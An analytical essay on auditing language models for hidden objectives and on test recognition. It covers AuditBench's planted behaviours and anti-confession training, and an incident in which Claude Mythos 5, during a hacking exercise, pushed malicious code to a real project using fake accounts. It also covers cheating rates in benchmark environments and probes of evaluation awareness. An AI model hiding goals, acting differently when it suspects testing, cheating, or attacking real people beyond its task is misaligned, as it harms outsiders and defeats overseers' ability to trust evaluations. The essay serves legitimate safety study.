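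The result shows that auditors can uncover an objective a model has been trained to hide. It is much weaker evidence about which kind of access matters most. Three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 30% and 95%. Researchers would need several teams with access to only internals or only training data to separate the value of the two, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

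### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor, since it can start each investigation afresh. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The more effective method also penalised examples of earlier confessions. With 14 behaviours, this produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

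The agent could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Extra tool | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
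| Sampling the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent asks the model to continue raw text without the usual chat format. Sampling the user's messages makes the model write what a user might say next. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. The helper is another language model that generates many varied prompts for the tool.

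White-box tools helped on some models but did not beat the best black-box tools. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools found the behaviour in an average of 46.9% of runs, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering was about 11 points worse than chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Text completion with a helper, a black-box tool, found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the same models. Where the training against confession was stronger, the white-box tools averaged 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone.

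Much of the best black-box tools' success may come from exposing traces of the training data. A model that has learned from documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce their content when it continues raw text. The model that flattered Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and this helped the agent identify the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. None of the white-box tools helped in this case. Casper and colleagues would class the traces of training data as outside-the-box evidence, although the agent had only black-box access.

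On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%.

The results also depend on the investigator agent. One white-box tool, a sparse autoencoder, splits activations into features that people can often label. For a model biased against AI regulation, the tool surfaced features about governance and regulation, and the agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs, up from one. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the tool correctly surfaced the format of such problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour, so a better investigator might get more from the same tool.

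Honesty steering failed differently, often making models admit to misbehaviour that they did not have. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rate cannot measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm about a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges during ordinary training, in which case all the success rates overstate how well the tools would find such faults.

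### An exercise that reached real people

Behavioural tests are useful only if the model behaves similarly in testing and in real use. But a prompt can contain signs that it belongs to a test, and if the model's outputs depend on those signs, the tester has caused a form of distribution shift.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The exercise had a real internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures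 in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation without an internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. The investigators added up to 16 statements to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

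After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 30%. Five other models also attacked frequently in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm.

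Both measurements are behavioural, but their results differ. A safety case based on the model's answers to questions would have predicted its actions incorrectly. Asking questions takes far fewer resources than simulating a long task, but a tester who does so instead has to show that the answers predict the actions.

### Why the same score can mean different things

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

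| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

By the 3/n rule, 100 independent scenarios without an attack would support a limit of only 3%, and only for scenarios like these.

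The two models that scored 0% also differ in their chains of thought, the intermediate text a model generates while working on a task. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, this text mostly mentioned practical barriers, so the model might attack more often where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5's text mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. However, the newer Anthropic models also showed much more awareness that the exercise might be a test of their behaviour, which makes this less reassuring. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

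Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the newer models' improvement to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause.

Recognition can also make a test overestimate the danger in real use, because a model might attack more readily if it treats the target as simulated. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contained a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret.

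The investigators used chains of thought because no other evidence explained the incident as well, but they acknowledge that these are hard to verify. The model generates its chain of thought, as it does its answers, and the chain may not match the computation behind its actions. Activations are closer to that computation, but the investigators did not examine them.

### Measuring recognition from inside

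Anthropic has been examining models' internal representations of test recognition in its system cards, the reports it publishes on tests of new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* already had sections on probing these representations and on inhibiting them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the company withheld the full results of tests that tempt a model into crimes such as blackmail, because the model often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model recognised the other runs as tests too, without mentioning it, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

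A model's internals could reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. In Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos series, they showed signs of this in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, treats the other 71% as a more reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Dropping the recognised runs would, on average, lose little statistical precision. If a model passed all of 1,000 independent tests, leaving out 290 of them would raise the upper limit on its failure rate only from 0.30% to 0.42%.

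However, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, recognition was most common in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown. If 50 of the 1,000 tests concerned shutdown and the model recognised 40 of them, the remaining ten would support a limit of only about 26%.

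The researchers also used steering to suppress the representations linked to testing and monitoring. Mythos Preview then cooperated more with human misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Its rate of bad behaviour stayed below that of two earlier, unsteered models. This is some evidence that the model's recognition of tests had not produced most of its good results. But steering may have weakened the model's refusals directly, without changing whether it treated the situation as real.

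Results in later cards are mixed. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The other 57% may still include transcripts in which the model represented the situation as a test without any visible effect.

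cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A recognised test might lead the model to avoid a harmful act or only to word an answer differently, and the two have very different consequences for a safety case.

A simple black-box experiment can measure part of this effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 treated half the runs in a benchmark as tests and these two rates applied, the measured cheating rate would be about 20%, compared with 34% in real use. These figures are only a guide, because telling a model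 that it is in a test may not have the same effect as letting it infer it.

### What would make the readings trustworthy

A figure like 43% is a measurement, and its meaning depends on the error rates of the instrument. Suppose the method flags some share of the transcripts in which recognition shaped a choice, and also flags a smaller share of the rest by mistake. The true share is then

(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

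With invented error rates, the same reading of 43% could mean very different things:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 69% |
| 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 90% | 20% | 33% |

To measure a probe's real error rates, researchers need transcripts for which they already know whether the model treated the prompt as a test. They usually know only whether the prompt was a test. They could use transcripts where the model's text mentions a test, but a probe that works on these may still miss unmentioned recognition, which is what they want it to find. AuditBench suggests training models to behave differently when a prompt contains a known sign of a test, then checking whether the probe detects it. However, this planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises naturally.

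A probe also needs testing on prompts from new sources. If all the test prompts used to fit it were long and all the real ones short, it could learn to measure length, much as the classifier in the National Academies' example identified bears by the snow. A useful control for steering is to add random changes of the same size. If these alter the model's behaviour as much as the chosen direction does, the result provides little evidence about test recognition. Engineers would have to repeat these checks after retraining the model, because the probe's weights were fitted to the old activations.

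Even then, a probe that finds nothing has limited value, because a linear probe can miss information that a more complicated classifier would find. Casper and colleagues' argument about political pandering holds only if every suitable classifier fails, and no auditor can try them all.

### Internals in a safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is close to an assurance case. Its argument about misalignment, a model's failure to act as its developers intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report supports this claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of the training actually used, and an assessment of the models themselves. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

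Several of these supports do not depend on how the new model behaves in tests, which helps if the model recognises the tests. But Littlewood and Strigini's caution about past experience also applies here, because a new model can differ considerably from the last one. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It raised the rating because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, a reason it had already discussed in its August 2026 risk report. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes more broadly from Mythos Preview that tests before release cannot support most of the safety argument, and that developers should rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling.

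The case for using internals is strongest where behaviour is ambiguous. If a model refuses to attack during a test, its outputs alone may not show whether it would also refuse outside one. Reading its internal states could help distinguish a refusal that depends on recognising the test from one that does not, and steering those states could check the result. More queries of the same kind would not separate the two if the model recognised all of them as tests.

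The objection is that present tools are incomplete and nobody knows their error rates well enough. AuditBench supports this, since white-box tools helped least with the models trained most heavily against confessing, and one of these tools produced false confessions. The most detailed internal evidence on Anthropic's models also comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Outside auditors would need similar access to check it.

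These weaknesses matter less when an alarming reading is only a reason to investigate. In the AuditBench case about AI regulation, the agent followed up on the internal features with ordinary questions until the model's answers revealed the bias, so the conclusion did not depend on the features being right. When a tool detects no problem, engineers have no such lead to follow. To count that result as evidence that a model is safe, they would have to know how often the tool misses real problems in models of that kind, and published benchmarks have measured this only for problems that researchers planted.
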